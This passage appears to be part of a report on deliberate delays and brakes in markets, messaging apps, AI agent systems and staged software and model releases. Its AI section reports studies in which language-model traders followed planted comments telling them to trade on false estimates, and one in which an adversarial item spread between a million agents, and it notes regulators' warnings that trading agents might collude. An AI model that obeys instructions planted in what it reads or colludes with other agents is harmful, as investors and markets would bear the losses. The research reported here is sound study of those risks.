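Chen and colleagues tested their model on E-mini futures, the contracts at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that between 2013 and 2020, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the threshold for a trading halt, and volatility rose faster as the threshold got closer. This fits the model, but markets are usually more volatile after a large fall whether or not a halt is near. A better test would compare these falls with similar ones that happened when no circuit breaker was in force.

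Jian and colleagues compared trading in Chinese index futures with and without circuit breakers. With circuit breakers in place, sudden large price jumps became more likely near the threshold for a halt, but prices were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Traders also became more eager to sell at once near the threshold, while the number of orders waiting to trade with them stayed about the same. In the period without circuit breakers, the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but jumps were not linked to the distance from where the threshold would have been.

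By contrast, *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) found that the prices of individual Chinese shares tended to keep falling as the market approached a threshold. The effect was stronger near the 7% threshold, which closed the market for the day, than near the 5% threshold, which halted trading for 15 minutes. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, because being unable to sell for longer is riskier. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility.

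Other researchers found that in 2015, after the index had fallen by 5%, it was no more likely than usual to keep falling towards 7%. They took this as evidence against a magnet effect. But China had no market-wide circuit breaker that year, so investors had no halt to fear. The result is more useful as a baseline for the two rapid falls of January 2016, and if anything makes them look more unusual.

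The Chinese evidence for some kind of magnet effect is therefore fairly good, but it comes from only four halts on two days. Xiang and Lu used more than 30 million observations, all from those two days. More observations per second would not show whether something else was frightening investors at the time.

American studies mostly reach more favourable conclusions. The exchanges' Working Group, whose advisers included large trading firms, found that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without doing harm. It saw no magnet effect, partly because prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. But this doesn't show whether the threshold sped up the fall before the halt. The four halts could hardly settle that question, because three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold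 one second after the market opened. There is better evidence against a magnet effect from 11 March, when the index fell by 6.07% and then recovered without reaching the 7% threshold.

The exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Prices steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts, and traders held back just before them instead of rushing to sell. The Federation's members run these halts, so it is not neutral. Markets often calm down after the kind of extreme moment that triggers a halt, even when trading continues. The Federation compared shares inside the S&P 500 with shares just outside it, but the halts applied to both groups, so the comparison does not isolate their effect.

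In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. They concluded that the halts helped on balance. Hui Chen, the finance professor who led the work on the magnet effect, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of malfunction before the halts and would probably have been fine without them.

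Halts can cause a different problem when the news is clear and the market only needs to adjust to it. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied short halts in E-mini futures just after the release of economic statistics and found that prices around the halts tended to move further than the news justified. A large price change may reflect panic or a correct response to a surprising figure, and a rule based on price alone halts trading in both cases.

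A halt might also protect parts of the market that are still working. Brugler and Linton (2014) concluded in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, but does help stop trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. A study of only the suspended share would miss this benefit.

China has not brought its rule back, while the SEC made the American one permanent in March 2022. In August 2026, Taiwan's exchange shortened the cooling-off periods in its trading rules after investors complained that long pauses kept them from adjusting their holdings during a sell-off. Analysts warned that price swings could grow, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.

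### Speed bumps

Some exchanges routinely delay orders by microseconds or milliseconds. These *speed bumps*, like batch auctions, are meant to make a small advantage in speed less valuable.

The best-known deliberate delay in markets is at IEX, an American exchange that holds up incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a coil of fibre-optic cable. IEX doesn't delay its own updates to *pegged orders*, whose prices automatically follow the wider market. If a fast trader learns of a price change 100 microseconds before IEX does, the trader's order still takes 350 microseconds to get through the coil, and IEX has updated the pegged order by the time it arrives. If IEX delayed everything equally, the race over stale quotes would end as before, because a market maker's cancellation would be held up as long as a rival's attempt to trade.

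IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and moved shares to the new system in alphabetical order of their symbols. A company's symbol has little to do with how its shares trade, so the staggered move was close to a natural experiment. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) compared the shares that had moved with those that had not and found that trading costs fell on average.

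However, IEX had already used the same delay for several years as a private trading venue. The change in 2016 was that other exchanges and brokers had to take its publicly displayed prices into account. The fall in costs may therefore have come from the wider use of a delayed market, and the study doesn't show what would happen if every exchange added a delay. Markets Media reports that Hu also found that after IEX became an exchange, it contributed no more than before to *price discovery*, the process by which trading brings new information into prices.

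A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, tried a less even-handed rule in September 2015. It delayed orders that would trade immediately by one to three milliseconds, but let market makers place and cancel certain orders without delay. If an investor tried to buy 10,000 shares by sending orders to several exchanges at once, market makers on Alpha could see the purchases on the other exchanges and raise their prices before the rest of the order arrived.

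Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf compared trading before and after Alpha introduced the delay. They found that market makers on Alpha earned more, while investors' trading costs rose across the Canadian market. In a Bank of Canada working paper, Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that the delay had affected costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay harder to isolate. The delay also gave market makers a speed advantage, so it was not a test of slowing a whole market.

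A delay may not reduce spending on speed. In a model by Aoyagi (2021), high-frequency traders are sometimes willing to pay more for fast technology when an exchange lengthens its delay.

These studies provide little evidence about crashes. The E-mini's price fell for 13 minutes during the flash crash, more than two million times as long as IEX's delay. That delay, about a third of a millisecond, gives a computer time to update a price but is too short for a human trader to judge whether prices still make sense.

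### Limits on forwarding messages

WhatsApp began limiting forwarding in 2018, after false rumours on the app led to mob killings in India. By early 2019, users everywhere could forward a message to at most five chats at a time, down from 20 in most countries and 256 in the app's early years.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the forwarding limits in a simulation. To make the network realistic, they joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and recorded each group's members. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. In the simulation, a random user starts spreading a message. Everyone in a group that receives it then has some chance of sharing it with up to 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit.

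Lower limits slowed the message down a great deal. With a limit of five, it could take ten times as long or more to reach everyone. But even under the strictest limit, a highly shareable message spread quickly through the whole network.

The simulation could hardly have produced any other result, because users in its basic version never lose interest. Each user who has seen the message keeps getting chances to share it, so in a connected network it eventually reaches everyone. A forwarding limit can delay the spread but not reduce the final reach. In the standard rumour model, where people do lose interest, forwarding to fewer people lowers *R*₀ and therefore the reach.

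Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which messages expire. A message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached almost all. But they tested this only with the limit of five, so it doesn't show how much further the message would have spread with a limit of 20 or 256. The difference could be large. Suppose a false story would reach everyone within 10 hours under the old limit and within 100 hours under the new one. If people stop caring about it after two days, the new limit prevents much of the spread instead of postponing it. About 80% of the real images that Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared from the groups within two days.

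The results were less encouraging when the timing was based on real messages. With a limit of five, a message in the Indian network could reach 60% of users in the first 200 minutes, which is faster than most fact-checkers work. A message took about two days to reach half of the users in Brazil, and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. The same limit may therefore leave enough time for a correction in one country but far too little in another.

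The simulation's limit is also stricter than the real one. A WhatsApp user who had forwarded a message to five chats could then forward it to five more, so the rule made mass forwarding tedious but not impossible.

In April 2020, WhatsApp went further and limited messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people to one chat at a time. The company soon reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages. This evidence comes from real users, and the rule probably contributed to a fall that large and sudden. But WhatsApp published only its own before-and-after figure, with no comparison group. The figure also doesn't measure the change in false messages in particular, or how many people copied the text into a new message to avoid the limit.

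Extra time helps only if corrections reach the people who are about to share. Reis, Melo and colleagues found in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) that false images kept circulating widely in Brazilian and Indian WhatsApp groups after fact-checkers had publicly debunked them. Reis and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp flag such images on the user's phone, which it could do without breaking the encryption of private messages.

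### Prompts before sharing

Some platforms ask people to reconsider just before they post. Unlike a forwarding limit, this prompt lets them go ahead after a second or two.

In 2020, Twitter began asking users who tried to retweet an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to retweet, but it did not say how many. TikTok tested a warning on videos whose claims fact-checkers could not verify, and asked users whether they were sure they wanted to share them. Sharing of these videos fell by 24%. Users got new information as well as a pause, so the result doesn't show how much the pause contributed.

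In 2022, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico published a randomised experiment run on Twitter. When software detected that a user was about to post something offensive, users in one group saw a message suggesting that they review it, while a comparison group saw no message. People who saw the prompt cancelled 9% of these posts and revised 22%. They posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the comparison group, partly because they also wrote fewer of them later. This later drop suggests that the prompt worked as a reminder of how to behave, since delaying one tweet would not affect the next.

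People can also learn to click through an interruption. Before the 2020 American election, Twitter encouraged users to add a comment whenever they retweeted. Overall sharing fell by 20%, but 45% of the added comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the change in December. Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales later found that the prompt, which applied to all users, had reduced the sharing of left-wing news outlets more than right-wing ones.

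In a larger test, published in 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues showed millions of Facebook users advertisements reminding them to think about accuracy. Users who had shared misinformation in the previous week became 2.6% less likely to do so again. The advertisements did not delay anyone, which suggests that some of the effect of sharing prompts comes from the reminder rather than the wait.

An online experiment on thinking time comes closer to separating the two. Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had participants judge news headlines within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then judge the same headlines again with no time limit or memory task. The second time, people believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones. The experiment didn't test sharing, though, and people often share things without asking themselves whether they are true.

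### What people did with the time

These delays differ in who has to wait and who can act in the meantime.

| Rule | What it slows | Who has to wait | What happened during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | All trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Every investor | Investors reconsidered their orders, and selling continued after all six halts in the first table |
| IEX's speed bump | Incoming orders, by 350 microseconds | Every trader, but not the exchange's own price updates | The exchange corrected stale prices |
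| TSX Alpha's speed bump | Orders that trade immediately, by 1 to 3 milliseconds | Mostly investors who wanted to trade at once | Market makers could withdraw their offers |
| WhatsApp's forwarding limit | Forwarding to many chats | People who forward in bulk | Fact-checkers gained time, but false images still circulated after they had debunked them |
| Twitter's prompts | A single post, by a few seconds | The person about to post | Some people read the article, or revised or dropped the post |

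Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, varied how useful the waiting time was. They put 80 students in groups of four. Each student held a share that would pay 20 points if the market turned out to be safe. If it was not, everyone who still had a share would be forced to sell. The first seller got 8 points, the next 6, then 4, then 2, so anyone who expected trouble wanted to sell before the others. Good or bad public news appeared every four seconds.

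In some sessions, trading stopped for 10 seconds when two students tried to sell within three seconds of each other. The pause was long enough for two more pieces of news to arrive. Each piece of news was right 67.5% of the time in half of the sessions and only 53% of the time in the other half.

When the news was fairly reliable, the halts raised the students' earnings, measured as a share of the maximum possible, by 6.7 percentage points, because fewer students sold shares that turned out to be safe. The halts lowered earnings by 5.6 points when the news was unreliable. Students in those sessions also made their first sale about three seconds earlier if they knew a halt was possible, which looks like a magnet effect. The loss in earnings shrank to 2.4 points in the second half of the rounds and was no longer statistically significant, so experience may have reduced the harm.

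With news this unreliable, the students would have needed a longer halt to learn much. A standard measure of evidence is how strongly each piece of news favours the truth on average. By that measure, the unreliable news would have taken about six minutes to provide as much evidence as the better news did in ten seconds.

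## AI agents in markets and online networks

Trading programs have been faster than people for decades, but most followed narrow rules. Many newer AI agents run on *large language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can read the news, decide what to do and act. They could change four things that mattered in the earlier evidence: how fast participants act, how alike they behave, how many others each is connected to, and how much time people have to step in.

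A language model usually takes a second or more to answer, so it is much slower than the high-frequency traders of 2010. But it speeds up decisions that used to take people minutes or hours, such as whether to move a company's deposits after a worrying announcement. An agent can also exchange messages with many other programs without anyone reading them. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that accidents are inevitable under these conditions. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that when the parts of a complex system are closely connected and leave little slack time, operators may not understand a failure soon enough to contain it.

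### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose each of 1,000 investment advisers has a 1% chance of misreading an announcement and telling clients to sell. If they make mistakes independently, about 10 will be wrong, and the chance that 30 or more will be is less than one in a million. Now suppose 1,000 firms use identical copies of one model with the same 1% chance of error. Usually none of the copies is wrong, but one time in a hundred they all are. The average number of mistakes is 10 in both cases. But a market that can absorb 50 mistaken sales would almost never be overwhelmed by the independent advisers, while the copies would overwhelm it after about one announcement in a hundred.

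Most groups fall between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error among *N* agents:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first part shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. The table applies the formula to the 1% chance of a mistake and gives the standard deviation of the share of agents who are wrong.

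| Correlation (ρ) | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| 1 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the variation in their trading that the gap between price and value didn't explain. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of this variation. More capable models were more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. This comparison used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the link between capability and similarity is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

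Ross and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question incorrectly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

Delaying messages between AI agents can slow an error that spreads from one agent to another, but not one that many copies of a model make at once. Suppose a false report says that a bank is failing. If one agent reads it and warns two others, who each warn two more, and so on, the report needs nine rounds to reach 1,000 agents. Delaying each message by a minute would then give the bank nine minutes to deny the report. But if 1,000 copies of one model read the report at the same time, they may all withdraw money within seconds without exchanging any messages, so the delay would not help. Using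 different models might help, and so might delaying withdrawals long enough to check the report.

### Simulated markets

Ross and colleagues built a simulated market in which the true value of an asset jumps from 100 to 120 and later falls to 90. They measured instability mainly by the average gap between price and value over 100 rounds. The gap shrank as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When all the traders were language models, the gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

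In another version, every language model received the same eight comments in each round, falsely saying that its estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly reflects how readily the models follow instructions in text they read. People might believe eight unanimous comments too, but Ross and colleagues didn't test people.

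Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did compare language models with people. They repeated an older laboratory experiment in which six participants predict the price of an asset over 50 periods. The price in each period is

(average prediction for the next period + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone predicts 60, which is the asset's true value, the price is 60. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so high predictions nearly come true. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They tested 15 models, each in markets of six identical agents.

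| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Ten other models | 0% | – | – |

Two thirds of the models formed no bubbles, while people formed them in five markets out of six. The bubbles that models did form grew faster than people's, and most took longer to burst.

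Mixing models to avoid identical errors did not make this market reliably stable. When Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. One reason is that the models adapted to each other. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini-3-Flash stopped predicting 60 and began following the trend, which earned it more than the others but made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini made the same switch, but its presence dampened the swings.

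The results of other experiments conflict in a similar way. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that language models priced an asset close to its true value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language models made typical human investor mistakes, such as expecting recent price changes to continue. The choice of model probably explains some of this conflict, and companies have since released much stronger models than those tested.

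### Following the crowd

AI traders may copy each other less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to buy or sell. On average across the four models, the AI traders traded on their private hints 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints because of what others had done in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

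The models sometimes relied too much on their own hints and too little on other people's trades, which also contain information. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often where doing so was profitable, but they remained reluctant. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that herding can cause rare, very large losses even when it is sensible.

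In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee replaced the hints' neutral colours with red for good news and green for bad, and the models made very few rational decisions. A thousand copies of a model could all make this mistake without seeing what any other trader had done. The low rate of herding is therefore good evidence against a crash caused by traders copying each other, but it doesn't rule out identical errors.

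### Errors that pass between agents

Harmful content can also spread between agents. In 2024, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that talked in random pairs. They gave one agent an item that made it misbehave and pass the item on, and the item spread exponentially to almost every agent. Because all the agents ran the same model, whatever worked on one was likely to work on the rest. Similarity between agents can therefore worsen contagion as well as cause simultaneous errors.

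Gu and colleagues' equations resemble the rumour model. In each round, an affected agent has a 50% chance of being able to pass the item to its partner. If each attempt succeeds with probability β, and affected agents recover with probability γ per round, the item dies out when γ is at least β/2. For example, if 80% of attempts succeed, at least 40% of affected agents must recover in each round for the item to die out.

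The way agents are connected also affects how much one faulty agent harms the group's work. In 2025, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues made one member of a small team of agents produce errors. The team's performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge each other's messages reduced the damage.

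Also in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli rewarded pairs of language models for choosing the same name for something. The whole group settled on one name, but a large enough committed minority could overturn it. This dependence on the minority's size is similar to threshold contagion.

These experiments measure time in rounds of conversation, and none compares fast messages with slow ones. They are useful for testing which defences work, but they don't show whether slowing agents down would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that methods for managing risks among multiple agents are still being researched.

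### The argument that AI will make crises faster

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will make markets calmer on most days but make crises faster and more severe. In their model, investors choose whether to stay in a market or run. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if there is no crisis. People who try to run get out in time with probability *p*, while AI investors always do. If a share μ of investors use AI, a crisis happens when the system's resilience, meaning the share of investors whose exit it can survive, is below

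(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

Suppose *c* is half of *b* and people get out 80% of the time. With only people in the market, a crisis happens if resilience is below 40%. This threshold rises to 45% if half of the investors use AI, and to 50% if all of them do. A system that could survive losing 42% of its investors is therefore safe only in the first of these three cases.

The term in square brackets is the average chance of getting out. A market in which everyone gets out 90% of the time has the same limit as one split evenly between AI that always does and people who do 80% of the time. In this model, AI makes the market more fragile by raising the average speed, and the difference in speed between AI and people has no separate effect. People who are too slow to get out leave their money in the market, much as sleepy depositors leave theirs in a bank.

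Danielsson and Uthemann give two other reasons for concern. More accurate information makes investors act alike, so nearly all of them stay when the system is sound and run when it isn't. And if AI systems rely on the same public information, that information can coordinate their expectations and start a self-fulfilling run.

However, the model does not specify how quickly a crisis unfolds. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* summarises the modellers' view that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours. They infer this from how fast AI can analyse events and act.

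Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) state that AI agents react within seconds, while the official response takes days or weeks. The slides use the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos to show the advantage of acting quickly. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura almost $2.9 billion. An AI system instructed to protect its bank would have good reason to sell first.

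Danielsson and Uthemann mainly want the authorities to act faster. They propose emergency lending that starts automatically in a crisis, and direct links that would let a regulator's AI query banks' systems about how they would react to a policy. Automatic lending might also prevent some runs, because investors who expect help to arrive in time have less reason to pull their money out.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Ex Machina*, using AI investors in a mutual fund. As in a bank run, early withdrawals can hurt those who stay. When theory allowed for either everyone or no one to withdraw, identical language models with identical instructions formed different expectations of each other, and only some withdrew. This is evidence that copies of a model don't always act together. But when each model received slightly different private information about the fund,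 their expectations became more alike and they behaved much as the theory predicts.

Anand and colleagues also tested *Q-learning* algorithms, which learn by trial and error. When the fund's investments could fail, these algorithms learned from occasional losses to withdraw too often, even from strong funds. Trading firms already commonly use trial-and-error learning, so excessive withdrawal may be the more immediate risk.

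Danielsson argues that people steady the market because they are more varied than AI systems. People produced bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' comparison, which counts against this argument, but six small laboratory markets are weak evidence about a whole financial system.

### What financial authorities have observed

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found signs that real markets are reacting faster. Since about 2017, when the technology behind language models appeared, American share prices 15 seconds after the Federal Reserve publishes its meeting minutes have been a better guide than before to their direction after 15 minutes. This looks more like quick adjustment to news than instability, and other changes in trading could also explain it.

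Most other official statements describe what could happen. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) summarises reports by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and two other organisations. The organisations expect AI to improve efficiency, but warn that AI systems could behave alike, firms could depend on the same suppliers, and automated decisions could spread rapidly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a research review, describes AI agents all selling at once as a plausible risk.

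Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that agents might also collude or make it harder to find a buyer or seller (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank was considering ways to shut such systems off, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

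The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes recent market stress with a more familiar cause. Hedge funds that cut their borrowing appear to have helped push up the interest rate on French government bonds, but the effects on other markets were limited. The report also says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

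So far, few financial firms let agents act with much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set limits, 22% gave them conditional autonomy and 2% gave them broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

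Nearly all the evidence on how groups of agents behave therefore comes from simulations. The Bank is adding to it with Project Logos, in which AI agents manage investments in simulated markets. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. If customers' agents could move savings on their own, deposits that now stay in place out of habit might leave as quickly as those of large companies.

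## Staged release of software and AI models

When a company updates its software for all customers at once, a fault can reach millions of them within minutes. A staged rollout limits how many people receive the update before the company knows whether it works.

### How a staged rollout works

1. The company gives the new version to a small first group, often called a *canary* after the birds that miners used to detect gas. If it picks the group at random, the people still waiting can serve as a comparison group.
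2. It measures crashes, complaints or other signs of harm for a set time.
3. It stops if these exceed a limit. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for staff who are eager to launch to explain away bad results.
4. If it stops, it returns the group to the old version, which engineers call *rollback*.
5. Otherwise it expands the release to a larger group and measures again.

Suppose a fault harms 1 in 10,000 users a day, the company recognises it after 50 cases, and rollback takes another day. In total, the fault harms 50 people plus those harmed during the day of rollback.

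| People who receive the update | Cases per day | Time until 50 cases | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 7 minutes | 10,050 |
| 1 million | 100 | 12 hours | 150 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 days | 60 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 days | 51 |

The company needs 50 cases whatever the size of the group, so a smaller group reduces only the harm done during rollback. Faster rollback also reduces that harm. If rollback took an hour instead of a day, a release to 100 million people at once would harm about 467 of them.

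The fault takes too long to show up in a very small group. In a group of 10,000, a two-week stage would produce about 14 cases, and the company would expand the release without recognising the problem. It would need about 36,000 users to see 50 cases in two weeks.

Faults are also harder to spot when the same problem has other causes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users a day would have had the problem anyway. In a group of a million, that is about 1,000 cases a day, give or take 32, so the fault's 100 extra cases stand out. In a group of 100,000, the fault adds 10 cases to a daily count that already varies by about 10. The company would need ten days of data to detect the fault as clearly as it could in one day with a million users.

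### Harm that appears late or only at scale

A two-week stage cannot reveal harm that takes three months to appear. Suppose a company gives a system to 1 million people on day 0, expands to 10 million on day 14 and reaches 100 million on day 28. If the harm appears after 90 days of use, the first cases appear on day 90, when all 100 million people have had the system for at least two months.

The first group still gives some warning, because the last group would not suffer the harm until day 118. If people can avoid the harm by stopping before then, four weeks may be enough. If the harm builds up from the first day, as when people slowly lose a skill, much of it has already happened. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on an AI system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

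Other harm appears only when most people use the system. Suppose 10,000 drivers leave a city each hour, and a navigation app sends all its users along a bypass that can carry 5,000 cars an hour. When 1% of drivers have the app, it sends 100 cars an hour along the bypass and saves those drivers time. At 10% it sends 1,000, which is still within the road's capacity. If the next stage includes everyone, it sends 10,000, twice what the road can carry.

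With smaller steps near the end, the company would see the jam at 60% and could go back to 40%. It would learn little from comparing users with people still waiting for the app, because the app changes the traffic for both groups.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released changes to the program itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

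CrowdStrike did not stage updates to the data that defined which suspicious activity its program looked for. Adam Meyers, a company executive, told a U.S. House hearing that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each to all customers in one session.

One such update went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When it looked for the 21st, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

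CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at airlines, banks and emergency services. Delta alone cancelled more than 5,500 flights. An insurance company estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

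Recovering from the faulty update took much longer than withdrawing it. Withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update but did not repair those that had crashed. Some recovered after several restarts. In most cases, as The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* describes, staff had to start the computer in safe mode (a limited version of Windows), delete the faulty file and restart the computer. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July, and about 99% of its installations on Windows computers were online again by 29 July.

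A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage, because the crashes were obvious and began soon after the update arrived. If 1% of the affected computers had received it first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Windows computers that were offline during those 78 minutes provide a rough comparison group, and they did not crash.

However, staging can reveal a fault only if something triggers it during a stage, and it had already missed the underlying fault. The program that supplied only 20 pieces of information had gone through CrowdStrike's staged process and had been in general use since February. Four earlier data updates had caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never had to read it.

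CrowdStrike now releases these data updates in stages too, and has added checks for this type of error. Customers can receive updates early, at the normal time or later, or refuse them. Meyers warned that customers who wait lack the latest protection. To know whether staging reduces harm overall, we would also have to count the attacks that succeed while customers wait.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the company also worked to speed up recovery, and that its software can now detect repeated crashes and put a computer into safe mode automatically.

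Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had already begun releasing updates gradually after a faulty update crashed its customers' computers in 2007.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 is an early example of staged release in AI. OpenAI staged it by the model's number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, instead of by the number of users. It released the smallest version first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse.

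| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who had early access to the larger versions. OpenAI said in its final announcement that the small difference between the two largest versions had made it more willing to release the last one.

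The waiting periods also showed how hard it was to recognise the model's text. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate, but OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written texts.

Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for extremist ideologies. Yet OpenAI found little sign that anyone was doing so. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that people discussed misuse on public forums after the first announcement, but that these discussions had declined by May. OpenAI could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who are harder to observe.

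By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich replicated it but decided not to publish the result, while two master's students at Brown University, who had not worked on language models before, published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

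This removed much of the reason for holding back the largest version. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy would no longer work, because determined people could replicate the model.

Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the delay had been "a useful experiment". But Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that it had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

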